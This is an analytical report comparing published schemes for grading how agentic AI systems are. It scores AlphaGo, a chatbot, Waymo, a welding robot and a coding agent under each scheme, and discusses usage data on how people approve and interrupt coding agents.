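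The idea that agents take the initiative dates back to at least 1995, when, according to Bent, Wooldridge and Jennings included it even in their "weak notion of agency". OpenAI's definition, however, excludes self-motivation.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because choosing when to act is different from choosing what to aim for. Suppose a landlord asks an agent to keep a building in good repair. Months later, the agent notices that the boiler pressure has been falling and books an engineer before anyone complains. It started the job itself to serve the landlord's goal, which can count as acting with limited supervision under OpenAI's definition. An agent that neglected the boiler to pursue a goal of its own, such as writing a novel, would be self-motivated in the sense that OpenAI leaves out.

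The Autonomous Agency Scale doesn't separate these. At level 4 for goal formation, a system pursues its own long-term objectives independently of its user's prompts. The boiler agent would probably get only a 3 while idle, because falling pressure is an event in the environment, whereas a companion that messages its user with a passing thought could get a 4. That ranking makes sense as a measure of independence from outside causes, but it is odd as a measure of agency, because only the boiler agent noticed a problem and acted on it.

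The trigger-removal test also gives no credit for deciding to do nothing. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, imagines a personal agent that has to handle a critical warning from its user's workplace, a health alert because the user has been still for hours, and a flurry of messages from relatives about something happening at school. A good assistant might raise the warning at once, save the health alert for a pause and summarise the messages later. One that interrupted three times would be more active but worse at its job. Ferreira therefore assigns a higher degree of agency to a system that can judge whether and when to act. A system that acts only when told can still be an agent, but to a lesser degree. Restraint and dormancy look the same from outside, so an assessor would need a record of what the system considered and rejected to tell them apart.

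Another scheme, from Bommarito and colleagues, counts stopping as part of agency. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarises it as requiring a goal, perception and action as a minimum, then adding repeated cycles of perceiving and acting, adaptation to feedback, and a defined stopping condition. A task agent that shuts down after finishing its work meets the stopping condition, but shutting down also keeps its idle score low on the Autonomous Agency Scale.

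Ferreira's position is the most persuasive. Deciding when to act is part of deciding how to reach a goal, so an agent that decides this without prompting has taken over more of the work, and it may act when nobody is watching. But a scheme should grade self-started activity separately from whether a system chooses its own goals. A landlord might welcome an agent that starts repairs by itself but not one that decides what the building is for.

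Self-started activity also changes what an inspector has to look at. Feng, Xiao and Shen found that some systems use code to enforce limits on contacting the user, while others rely on an instruction that the model may not follow. A user who tells an AI companion not to message at night can't tell from the conversation which method it uses.

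## Which dimensions match across the schemes and which do not

The names of the dimensions are a poor guide to which ones match. OpenAI's scheme and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's both include "goal complexity", but only in OpenAI's is a system meant to score higher if it can pursue a wider range of goals. Chan and colleagues have no dimension called "autonomy", but they grade much of what other schemes include under that name. It is more useful to compare what an assessor has to find out about a system to score it on each dimension.

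The table lists eleven such questions. "Own" means a scheme has a dimension mainly for that question, "part" means the answer affects a broader dimension, and a dash means no dimension covers it.

| Question | Chan and colleagues | OpenAI | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Aguirre | Morris and colleagues | Bent | Presgraves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the method? | Own: underspecification | Part: adaptability, independent execution | Part: autonomy | Part: autonomy | Part: autonomy | Part: autonomy | Part: goal formation |
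| Who approves each action? | Own: directness of impact | Part: independent execution | Part: autonomy | Part: autonomy | Part: autonomy | Part: autonomy | – |
| Who starts the activity? | – | – | Part: autonomy | Part: autonomy | Part: autonomy | – | Own: the idle scores |
| Does it pursue a goal? | Own: goal-directedness | – | Part: goal complexity | Part: autonomy | – | Own: goal-directed behaviour | Part: goal formation |
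| Who sets the goal? | – | – | Part: goal complexity | Part: autonomy | Part: autonomy | Part: goal-directed behaviour | Own: goal formation |
| How demanding are its goals? | – | Own: goal complexity | Own: goal complexity | Part: autonomy | – | Part: goal-directed behaviour | Part: goal formation |
| How far ahead does it plan? | Own: long-term planning | Part: environmental complexity | Part: goal complexity | Part: autonomy | – | Part: goal-directed behaviour | Part: goal formation |
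| How much can it change? | – | – | Own: efficacy | – | – | Part: environmental interaction | Part: environmental agency |
| How broad is it? | – | Part: goal complexity, environmental complexity | Own: generality | Own: generality | Own: generality | – | – |
| How competent is it? | Part: underspecification | Part: all four | Part: generality | Own: intelligence | Own: performance | Part: autonomy | Part: environmental agency |
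| Does it learn? | – | – | – | Part: generality, intelligence | Part: generality | Own: learning and adaptation | – |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define their autonomy levels without mentioning who starts a task, but they rate ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2 partly because a person has to start each one. Aguirre lists developing one's own goals among the abilities behind autonomy but leaves it out of his legal test for strong autonomy. Scales that grade only autonomy, such as Feng and colleagues', mostly cover the first two questions.

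No property is scored as a separate dimension in more than three of the seven schemes. Breadth comes closest to being standard, but three other schemes leave it out entirely.

### What nearly all the schemes grade

All seven schemes grade some form of independence from people. Each gives a higher score to a system that works out its own method, and all except Presgraves's also consider whether people approve or supervise what it does. Most also grade the pursuit of goals in some form, though Shavit and colleagues assume the system has a goal, and Morris and colleagues don't grade goal pursuit. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, similarly find that most definitions of agency in AI rely mainly on autonomy and goal-directedness.

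The medical review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* treats autonomy as separate from how agentic a system is, and as dependent on how much control people keep. It calls a system agentic if the system pursues an explicit goal by planning, keeping track of context, choosing tools or actions, checking the results and adapting. A hospital system that plans a patient's tests but waits for a doctor's approval at every step could therefore be fully agentic by this definition and still score low on most autonomy scales.

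### Four questions inside "autonomy"

Suppose an office manager uses an AI agent to buy supplies. The manager could tell it exactly what to order and let it pay without asking, or let it choose the products and shops but approve every payment. On Chan and colleagues' dimensions, the agent is high on directness of impact and low on underspecification in the first arrangement, and the reverse in the second. A single autonomy scale hides this difference because it can only place one arrangement above the other or rate them equal.

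Chan and colleagues themselves don't always keep the two apart. They cite a proposal to require a human in the loop for lethal autonomous weapons, which they say ensures that "all agency rests with human controllers". But a weapon that finds and selects targets by itself, then waits for someone to press a button, is still high on underspecification, so by their own characteristics it keeps some agency. That person may also know only what the weapon reports.

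Another question is who starts the activity. The office agent might wait for the manager to ask for paper, or it might notice that the paper is running out. In its main example, *Exploring Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a conference paper, counts the programming assistant GitHub Copilot as agentic because it observes the engineer and adapts the code on its own initiative. It does not count an analytical tool that works only when a person starts it. The paper adds that the person using the analytical tool keeps complete control over the outcome, but control is separate from initiative, since an assistant can offer a suggestion unasked and still leave the engineer to accept or reject it.

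The schemes also differ in how they treat the source of an agent's goals. A manager may want to spend less on paper, or the agent may decide for itself that the office should go paperless. Aguirre distinguishes goals that come from a system's training, goals that a user supplies and goals that the system creates. He thinks autonomy and following one's own goals tend to go together, and calls an obedient autonomous agent "a concept in tension". Shavit and colleagues have almost exactly this kind of agent in mind, since they generally assume that people set the goals. An agent that buys the right paper for a year without supervision is both obedient and autonomous. The tension Aguirre describes may be real for very capable systems, but it isn't a reason to put autonomy and obedience on one scale.

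The difference between what an agent is allowed to do and what it is able to do complicates all four questions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that philosophers distinguish negative freedom (freedom from certain external constraints) from positive freedom (the capacity to pursue goals without assistance). An agent that may spend any amount but can't use the shop's website has only negative freedom, while one that could do all the buying but has to wait for approval has only positive freedom.

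*Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* distinguishes between what an agent's design makes possible, what the agent has permission to do, and what it actually does. It compares an agent to an employee who has full administrator access to a computer system but, by policy, does only a few everyday tasks. The paper grades agents by what their design makes possible, because nobody can guarantee that permissions and monitoring will hold a capable agent below that level. This is sensible for planning safeguards but less useful to a customer who wants to know how much an agent will do without asking, because that depends on its permissions.

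The schemes also treat requests for help differently. Shavit and colleagues list possible benefits of making a system more agentic, including a personal assistant that asks its user clarifying questions at well-chosen times. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that consults its user has less autonomy than one that doesn't. *Agentic LLM-based robotic systems for real-world applications*, a review of robots controlled by language models, similarly rates the VADER system as only moderate on autonomy because the robot carries on until it is stuck and then seeks help from a person or another robot. The review rates VADER's adaptability low, although finding help is a way of adapting.

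Assessors can resolve most of this disagreement by asking what the request is for. Only a request for permission, such as permission to pay, clearly shows that an assistant has less freedom to act, because it hands the decision to the user. An assistant that asks whether its user prefers recycled paper is learning more about the goal, and one that asks how to fill in a form lacks a skill.

### Planning and demanding goals

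Only Chan and colleagues give long-term planning its own dimension. OpenAI counts a long time horizon towards the complexity of the environment, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count it towards the complexity of the goal, and Aguirre puts planning under autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues come close to treating planning as a form of autonomy, since they describe agents as a shift towards systems that make plans for contexts nobody specified in advance.

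A system with a more complex goal doesn't necessarily plan further ahead. A program that manages a reservoir might have the single goal of keeping enough water for the summer, but it has to plan months ahead because every release in February affects what it can do in July. An emergency system on an aircraft has a more complex goal if it must balance speed, height, fuel and the distance to several airports, but it might have to do this within two minutes.

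The difference in time horizon matters for supervision. The reservoir's operators have months to notice a mistake but may not recognise it until summer, while the aircraft's crew will see the result almost at once but have little time to intervene. *Exploring Agentic AI Systems* would capture this difference because it lists goal complexity and time horizon as separate factors.

Boddy and Joseph treat goal persistence as another separate property. Long-term planning and persistence both involve time, but a test of one would not measure the other. A system could draw up a ten-year plan and drop it when the conversation moved to another subject, or it could return to a very simple goal every day for ten years.

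### Three ways to treat impact

Chan and colleagues score impact by whether the system affects the world directly or through a human. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider how large and lasting the effects are, and how much they matter to people. The schemes from OpenAI, Aguirre, and Morris and colleagues have no dimension for impact.

"Directness of impact" and "efficacy" both concern impact, but an assessor who treated them as the same dimension could rank two systems in opposite orders depending on which definition they used. A chatbot that helps a finance minister choose a tax rate could affect millions of people, but it scores low on directness because the minister decides. A robot that waters one houseplant scores high on directness but affects almost nothing.

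Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own examples partly obscure this. They contrast a medical AI that suggests diagnoses for a doctor to review with one that gives treatment through connected devices. The treatment system has more efficacy in their scheme, but the main difference is that no doctor stands between it and the patient. Both systems could deal with the same patients and illnesses.

A reasonable argument for including some form of impact is that a thing unable to influence any environment isn't an agent. That supports requiring a minimum of influence, but it doesn't show that more influence makes something more of an agent. A night guard at a nuclear power station can do far more damage than one at a furniture warehouse, but isn't more of an agent if both have the same freedom and the same kind of instructions. The size of the impact is better treated as part of the risk. There is a stronger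 case for counting directness as part of agenticness, because it concerns whether the system or a person carries out the action.

Shavit and colleagues take roughly this view, since they treat physical consequences as raising the stakes, not the degree of agenticness. The drawback is that their scheme gives the same score to an agent with access to a test database and one with access to the live version, if the databases are equally complex and the agents perform equally well.

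### Should generality count?

The schemes disagree most sharply about breadth and skill. One argument for counting generality as agency is about control. Aguirre points out that a top chess program may make moves that no human could predict, but it generally won't do anything except play chess. Only its results are unpredictable, whereas a general-purpose system can be unpredictable in its results, scope and behaviour. For example, GPT-4's developers trained it to generate text accurately, and it acquired many abilities that they neither predicted nor intended.

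Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" to stress that people do not fully control learning systems. If a lack of control is the reason for grading agency, it seems odd to leave out generality, which makes systems harder to control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that a general agent can carry risks from one sector into another and may behave unexpectedly when people use it in contexts its developers didn't anticipate.

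Generality also has a long history in theories of the ideal agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite AIXI, a mathematical model that Marcus Hutter presented in 2005. AIXI can in principle learn any pattern that a computer could produce and act well in any environment that a computer could simulate. No computer can run it, so it serves as a benchmark. Because AIXI models an optimally intelligent agent, its breadth may reflect intelligence more than agency.

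The argument against counting generality is that breadth and independence can vary separately. An eye surgeon is no less of an agent than a family doctor who treats many different complaints. A chatbot that can discuss medicine, law and poetry but only answers questions is very general, yet it hardly acts. The robotics review, which explicitly grades "agenticness", covers autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, adaptability and decision-making, and has no column for breadth.

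Aguirre's point about unpredictability doesn't fully answer this. Some things that make a system hard to control, such as poor documentation or a careless owner, are not forms of agency. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from bugs, which also lead to behaviour nobody wanted. Generality is relevant to how much damage a loss of control could do, but a scheme can include it without classing it as agency.

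Breadth is also a limited guide to social effects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a general technology transforms an economy only if it also keeps improving, spreads through that economy and leads to complementary inventions.

### Should competence count?

A wiki entry on the forum site GreaterWrong makes competence part of agenticness, which it defines as the property of acting *effectively* to achieve one's goals. By this account, the more agentic something is, the better an observer can predict its actions from its goals, because it will do whatever is most likely to succeed. Someone who knows that a strong chess program's goal is to win can predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing, but can't assume the same of a weak program.

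This is compatible with Aguirre's argument. It links agency to being predictable and he links generality to being unpredictable, but the two arguments concern different predictions. An observer may be confident that a strong system will reach its goal without knowing which moves it will make. But the observer has to know the goal, and Aguirre worries partly that a system may develop goals that observers don't know.

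Shavit and colleagues have a practical reason to include competence. They describe agentic systems as capable of a wide range of actions and reliable enough that a reasonable user could trust them to act on complex goals. Someone deciding whether to delegate a job cares about both range and reliability.

However, competence and agency are separate in GreaterWrong's examples. The entry says that a rock lacks agency for internal reasons, because it has no goals and can't act, while a child whose parents allow no freedom lacks agency for external reasons. Improving the child's skills wouldn't help while the parents still made every decision. A clumsy agent with a credit card, though, may have plenty of freedom to act.

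Mixing capability with agency also causes trouble for regulators. *Mind the Gap* (2026) surveys eleven regulatory and industry frameworks, including the EU AI Act and NIST's work, and finds that legal definitions consistently conflate what a model can do with the architecture that makes a system agentic. Rules meant for systems that act might then cover a very capable model with no tools but miss a mediocre one with access to a payment system. Boddy and Joseph want regulators to be able to limit agency in particular fields and insurers to be able to price policies by it. Both would be hard to do fairly if a system's agency score rose whenever it became more capable.

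Some competence is still necessary, because a program that fails at everything it attempts may give an observer no evidence that it is pursuing a goal. But this supports only a minimum standard, as with impact. Above that minimum, it is clearer to grade competence separately.

Generality can't be fully separated from competence, because an assessor has to decide how well a system must do a task before it counts. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes Morris and colleagues' term for this standard, a "target performance threshold". Suppose that, of 100 tasks, a general assistant beats half of skilled adults at 80 but beats 90% of them at only 10, while a research system beats 90% of skilled adults at 40 and fails at the rest. The assistant is broader if the threshold is the 50th percentile, by 80 tasks to 40, but the research system is broader if the threshold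 is the 90th, by 40 to 10. Two schemes that both score generality could therefore rank the same systems differently because they use different thresholds.

Including generality and competence in a scheme is less of a problem when readers can separate them from the other scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report generality separately, so a reader who doesn't think it is part of agency can ignore that score. In OpenAI's scheme, breadth and performance affect several components, so a reader can't remove their effect.

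### What feature counts can show

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) looks for agreement among published definitions of AI agents and agentic AI by checking them for the elements of the OECD's existing definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources mentioned objectives and outputs, while only four mentioned data and input. The OECD also found that autonomy was prevalent, influence on the environment and adaptiveness were frequent but not universal, and inference was often only implicit.

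The perfect score for objectives and outputs is weak evidence of agreement about agents, because the OECD defines *any* AI system as one that infers, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to generate outputs. A spam filter has both, so these features can't distinguish an agent from other AI. PPC Land adds that the outputs in definitions of agents are typically actions, which does help, but the count doesn't require outputs to be actions. The OECD's list also has no separate category for planning, breadth or competence, so it can't show whether the sources agree about those.

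*Towards Agentic AI Governance*, by Mubarak Raji and Masooda Bashir of the University of Illinois, counts features in academic work. They searched several databases for papers from 2020 to 2025 and found more than 3,000, of which about 995 concerned AI governance. They then removed 552 papers about physical devices such as driverless cars and drones, and 389 about related technologies such as generative AI. Of the remaining 54, they dropped 33 that had not passed peer review, which left 21. They list the works under each feature, and counting the names gives these totals:

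| Feature | Works (of 21) | What Raji and Bashir mean by it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | 16 | Pursuing definite, complex goals |
| Autonomy | 15 | Perceiving, predicting, learning, planning and carrying out a task with little or no human intervention |
| Adaptability | 14 | Reacting efficiently to changes in the environment |
| Environmental interaction | 14 | Engaging with the environment, detecting changes and modifying the approach |
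| Learning capability | 13 | Learning from data or by trial and error |
| Workflow optimisation | 9 | Streamlining work |
| Multi-agent systems | 9 | Communicating and coordinating with other agents |
| Temporal coherence | 1 | Working consistently over time by using memory and awareness of its current state |

Several of these features overlap. Autonomy includes learning and planning, so a work that mentions a system's ability to learn could count towards both autonomy and learning capability. Adaptability and environmental interaction both involve noticing a change and responding to it. Eleven of the 21 works appear under all of the first five features. That could mean researchers largely agree, but overlapping definitions would produce much the same result.

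Raji and Bashir also say that when a work did not expressly list a feature, they sometimes inferred it from the work as a whole. For example, they credited one survey with workflow optimisation because it said that agentic AI performs task management. This is a reasonable way to summarise a varied literature, but it means the totals partly reflect how the reviewers read it. The low total for temporal coherence understates how many authors discuss the idea, because the term is Bent's own and, as Raji and Bashir note, others discuss memory in different words.

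Their selection rules also affect the result. The 21 works do not include OpenAI's paper or Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's preprint, although both propose full sets of dimensions. Four of the 21 are not listed under any feature. Three of those are legal analyses, which focus more on who the principal is and who pays for harm than on what the system can do.

A similar difficulty affects Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's comparison of seven definitions. They cite the same phrase, about simulated characters who "plan the next day", as evidence that one definition includes both efficacy and goal complexity. An analyst who has only a few words to interpret can read almost any feature into a definition.

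The two surveys also count coordination between agents, or treat it as important, but none of the seven schemes has a dimension for it. Presgraves's social agency comes closest, but it mostly concerns conversations and emotions. The OECD describes "agentic AI" as generally made up of several coordinated agents that divide tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* holds that using multiple agents is not enough to make a system agentic. The OECD uses "agentic" mainly to describe how engineers build a system, while the medical review uses it to describe how the system behaves.

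The meaning of "agency" varies even more. PPC Land reports that the OECD uses the word for the capacity to formulate goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt strategically, whereas Safin and Balta use it for what a system can perceive and affect. A program that makes irreversible payments according to fixed rules has very high agency on Safin and Balta's scale and almost none in the OECD's sense. Definitions can also change within one line of work, as when Lassiter and Bent replace Bent's definition of temporal coherence with one based on logical consistency across memory, context and intent. An assistant that remembers everything its user said last month could still lack temporal coherence under the new definition if it contradicts itself.

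Frequent mention of a dimension is good evidence that researchers share a vocabulary, but weak evidence that they mean the same thing by it. The agreement about independence from people is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the word "autonomy". Chan and colleagues, for example, grade such independence under other names. A count of features can miss this agreement. Raji and Bashir leave Chan and colleagues' 2023 paper out of the row for autonomy and list it only under goal complexity, which is not one of the paper's four characteristics.

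## The same five systems scored under each scheme

Five systems show how much the choice of scheme matters: AlphaGo, a text-only chatbot, a Waymo driverless car, a factory robot that welds car doors, and a coding agent of late 2026. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published scores for the first three, using ChatGPT-3.5 as the chatbot. They also scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a forerunner of today's coding agents.

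### Four published profiles

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude and Waymo receive the same goal complexity level for different reasons. Claude coordinates work on several objectives and carries out long sequences of actions, while Waymo's car balances safety, speed and comfort as it plans a route.

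These scores come from the 2025 preprint. It is unclear from the report by ifeng.com (凤凰网) whether the *Nature* version moved Waymo from E.4 to E.3, but that change alone would not affect any of the rankings of these four systems.

One profile *dominates* another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The four systems form six pairs:

| Pair | Higher on all four dimensions | Higher without generality |
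|---|---|---|
| Claude and ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude | Claude |
| Claude and AlphaGo | Claude | Claude |
| Waymo and AlphaGo | Waymo | Waymo |
| Waymo and Claude | Neither | Waymo |
| Waymo and ChatGPT-3.5 | Neither | Waymo |
| AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 | Neither | Neither |

Dominance ranks three of the pairs when all four dimensions are included. Without generality, it ranks five, and Waymo ranks above all three other systems. So a robotaxi ranks as more agentic than a language model with tools only if generality is excluded.

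No other dimension has this effect. Dropping efficacy or goal complexity changes none of the six results, and dropping autonomy changes only one, putting ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo. Dropping a dimension cannot reverse a ranking, because a system that scores at least as high as another on all four dimensions also does so on any three of them.

The taxi ranks as more agentic than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It drives itself for hours on busy streets, and Claude scores higher only on breadth. Some readers will find this ranking absurd, but to reject it they must either count breadth as part of agency or dispute one of the other scores.

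### Adding a factory robot and a coding agent

The factory robot is a simple one that repeats movements an engineer programmed. The coding agent is Anthropic's Claude Code, running a late-2026 model with automatic approval on, so it doesn't ask before each step. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have not scored either system, so the levels below come from applying their definitions.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
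|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | 1: does a single automated task | 3: has constrained control of a physical environment | 1: pursues one goal directly | 1: can only weld |
| Coding agent | 4: does whole jobs alone and asks when something is unclear | 3: acts through a computer, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 4: plans, writes, tests and repairs a program | 4: its model can do most kinds of cognitive work |

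The coding agent dominates AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 and the factory robot. Waymo dominates AlphaGo and the robot. Neither the coding agent nor Waymo dominates the other, because the agent is broader and Waymo has more efficacy.

This last result depends on how the assessor fills the gap in the efficacy matrix, which has no column for software that acts directly on live computer systems. An assessor who treated such systems like physical environments could put the coding agent at E.4. The agent would then score higher than Waymo on generality and tie with it on the other three dimensions, so it would dominate Waymo only if generality is included.

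### Chan and colleagues' characteristics

Chan and colleagues do not define levels or rate any of the five systems in full. The "low", "medium" and "high" ratings in the table are this report's, based on their definitions, and compare only these five systems with one another.

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | High: chooses its own moves | Low: a person placed its stones in the Lee Sedol match | High: maximises its chance of winning | High: each move affects the rest of the game |
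| Chatbot | Medium: chooses how to answer, one reply at a time | Low: the user decides what to do with the answer | Low: most conversations have no measurable target | Low: rarely plans beyond its reply |
| Waymo | High: receives a destination and works out the driving | High: drives the car itself | High: a safe arrival is measurable | Medium: plans one trip |
| Factory robot | Low: an engineer programmed each movement | High: welds the metal itself | Medium: makes good welds unless a door is crooked | Low: repeats a fixed sequence |
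| Coding agent | High: works out how to make a requested change | High: edits files and runs programs itself | Medium: has a target when there are tests, but often there are none | High: later changes depend on many earlier ones |

AlphaGo now dominates the chatbot, whereas neither dominates the other under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme. AlphaGo is more goal-directed and plans further ahead, and the chatbot's breadth no longer helps it. Waymo and the coding agent both dominate the chatbot and the factory robot, but neither dominates the other.

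AlphaGo's low directness is almost a technicality, since the person who placed its stones only copied its moves. If AlphaGo played on a computer board, its directness would be high, and it would score at least as high as the other four systems on every characteristic. This is a strange result for a program that can only play a board game, and it arises because none of the four characteristics accounts for breadth or for how much an action matters.

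The factory robot is as direct as Waymo and more direct than the chatbot, so it doesn't rank below the chatbot, even though Chan and colleagues say that many such robots have no agency.

### OpenAI's components

OpenAI's 2023 scheme has no levels either, so these ratings are also an application of its definitions.

| System | Goal complexity | Environmental complexity | Adaptability | Independent execution |
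|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Medium: has one goal, which is very hard for people | Low: plays one board game | Medium: handles new positions but not new rules | High: plays whole games without help |
| Chatbot | Medium: can pursue many goals, few of them hard | Medium: covers many subjects, but without tools or long jobs | Medium: can answer unfamiliar requests | Low: someone has to check its answers |
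| Waymo | Medium: has a narrow goal that takes people some training | Medium: works in one domain with many other road users | Medium: handles surprises but may ask for help | High: completes ordinary trips without a driver |
| Factory robot | Low: makes the same weld each time | Low: works at one fixed station | Low: can't correct for a crooked door | High: welds all day without help |
| Coding agent | High: can pursue many goals, some hard for professionals | High: uses several tools on long jobs | High: changes its plan when a test fails | Medium: often finishes long jobs but still makes mistakes |

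Waymo dominates AlphaGo, the chatbot and the factory robot. AlphaGo dominates the robot. The coding agent has the highest rating on three components, but it dominates only the chatbot, because the other three systems are more reliable at what they do.

The robot rates high on independent execution because its goal is easy. It makes the same weld thousands of times, while people ask the coding agent to do things that may never have been done before. If developers gave the coding agent only simple jobs, it would succeed more often and its rating might rise, even though its abilities hadn't changed. A fairer comparison would measure how reliably each system achieves goals of similar difficulty, but no such goals exist for a welding robot and a coding agent.

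### Aguirre's properties and the user's role

Aguirre classifies systems as strong or not strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades only the user's role, from L1, where the user operates the system, to L5, where the user can only observe it or switch it off. An asterisk means the source did not rate that system, so the rating here applies the source's published definition.

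| System | Strong in autonomy? | Strong in generality? | Strong in intelligence? | User-role level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | No* | No* | Yes* | L5* |
| Chatbot | No | Yes | No | L1 |
| Waymo | Yes | No | Yes* | L4* |
| Factory robot | Yes | No* | No* | L5* |
| Coding agent | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | L4 |

Aguirre's published chatbot example is GPT-4, which is newer and more capable than ChatGPT-3.5 but still strong only in generality. He lists robots as strong in autonomy without saying which kinds of robot he means. The welding robot qualifies on a literal reading because it does many-step physical work with little oversight. Waymo's intelligence rating is based on the assumption that it drives as well as an expert human.

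The coding agent dominates every other system on Aguirre's properties because it is strong in all three. Waymo dominates AlphaGo and the factory robot. If Waymo were not strong in intelligence, it would tie with the robot, and neither Waymo nor AlphaGo would dominate the other.

The user-role levels give a very different order. Staufer and colleagues rate ordinary chat at L1, and their index puts Claude Code at L4 when it has automatic approval. AlphaGo fits L5 because nobody has to choose or approve its moves. The factory robot also fits L5 because workers can watch it and press an emergency stop but take no part in the welding. Waymo fits L4 better because it may ask for human help in unusual cases, although that help comes from the company rather than the rider, who is the user.

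Ranking a welding robot above a coding agent looks wrong only if the levels are supposed to measure agency. Feng and his co-authors explicitly separate autonomy from agency, and they wrote the levels for AI agents, not for machines with a fixed program. Even so, the robot shows how an autonomy level can mislead when used to measure agenticness. An assessor could also argue that the robot belongs at L1, because people did all the planning before it started.

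### Which orderings survive

The next table lists the higher system in each of the ten pairs. A dash means that neither system dominates the other, and "Tie" means that both have the same user-role level.

| Pair | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Chan and colleagues | OpenAI | Aguirre | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, chatbot | Coding agent | Coding agent | Coding agent | Coding agent | Coding agent |
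| Waymo, chatbot | – | Waymo | Waymo | – | Waymo |
| Waymo, factory robot | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo | Factory robot |
| Waymo, AlphaGo | Waymo | – | Waymo | Waymo | AlphaGo |
| Coding agent, factory robot | Coding agent | Coding agent | – | Coding agent | Factory robot |
| Coding agent, AlphaGo | Coding agent | – | – | Coding agent | AlphaGo |
| Coding agent, Waymo | – | – | – | Coding agent | Tie |
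| AlphaGo, chatbot | – | AlphaGo | – | – | AlphaGo |
| AlphaGo, factory robot | – | – | AlphaGo | – | Tie |
| Factory robot, chatbot | – | – | – | – | Factory robot |

The coding agent ranks above the chatbot under every scheme, and this is the only ordering they all share. Waymo also ranks above the chatbot under every scheme that orders the two, but two schemes leave them unordered because they count the chatbot's breadth separately.

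Four pairs of systems change order depending on the scheme: Waymo and the factory robot, Waymo and AlphaGo, the coding agent and the factory robot, and the coding agent and AlphaGo. In each case, the order under the user-role levels conflicts with the order under the schemes that grade several dimensions. Those four schemes never contradict one another in the table, but they differ in which pairs they can rank.

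That agreement is weaker than it looks. Dominance is a cautious test that avoids many contradictions by leaving pairs unranked. Small changes to the schemes also create reversals. Dropping generality from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme puts Waymo above the coding agent, the opposite of Aguirre's ordering. On Chan and colleagues' characteristics, AlphaGo on a computer board would rise above Waymo and the coding agent.

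### One coding agent at several levels

The coding agent's place in these orderings depends on a setting its user can change in seconds. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry assigns L1 to planning only and L4 to automatic approval. Between those settings, the agent asks for permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside the folder where it started.

The index doesn't give that middle setting its own level, and its definitions could place it at L1 or L4. It fits L1 in that the agent needs a request or approval before it acts. But an L1 user does the high-level planning, whereas Claude Code makes its own plan and asks the user to approve the steps. That is closer to L4, where the agent plans and the user approves consequential actions. An assessor has to decide whether the planning or the number of approvals matters more.

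Turning off automatic approval changes how the coding agent compares with AlphaGo, even though the agent's model and tools stay the same. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the agent's autonomy falls from A.4 to about A.2, because the user has to stay engaged. That is below AlphaGo's A.3, so the agent no longer dominates AlphaGo. On Chan and colleagues' characteristics, the agent's directness falls from high to low, and AlphaGo then dominates it.

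Aguirre's classification doesn't change, because a system counts as strong in autonomy if somebody could easily make it act without much oversight. This is the safer rule for a regulator worried about what a product could do after release, but it doesn't measure how much supervision a company's own staff provide.

By default, Claude Code users approve each action, but they can switch to full automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. So one version of Claude Code can run at several autonomy levels on the same day.

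Experienced users kept paying attention even though they approved more actions automatically. They interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the data can't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

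Anthropic also found that the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that capability was not the only cause. The number of users was also growing quickly, so some of the change may reflect who was using the product.

Even the L4 rating is open to question. An L4 agent should involve the user only when it is stuck or needs approval. When Anthropic examined why Claude Code stopped work on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which is how an L3 agent consults its user. Requests for missing credentials or access made up 12% of stops, and requests for approval or confirmation 11%, both of which fit L4. These figures cover all interactive use, so they don't show how Claude Code behaves with automatic approval alone, but they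 suggest that one agent can move between L3 and L4 within a single job.

*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) recommends choosing a level for each task and asking what checks would justify it. An engineer might let an agent tidy up a well-tested program without review but approve every change it makes to a payment system. A single score for the whole product doesn't show how the level varies by task.

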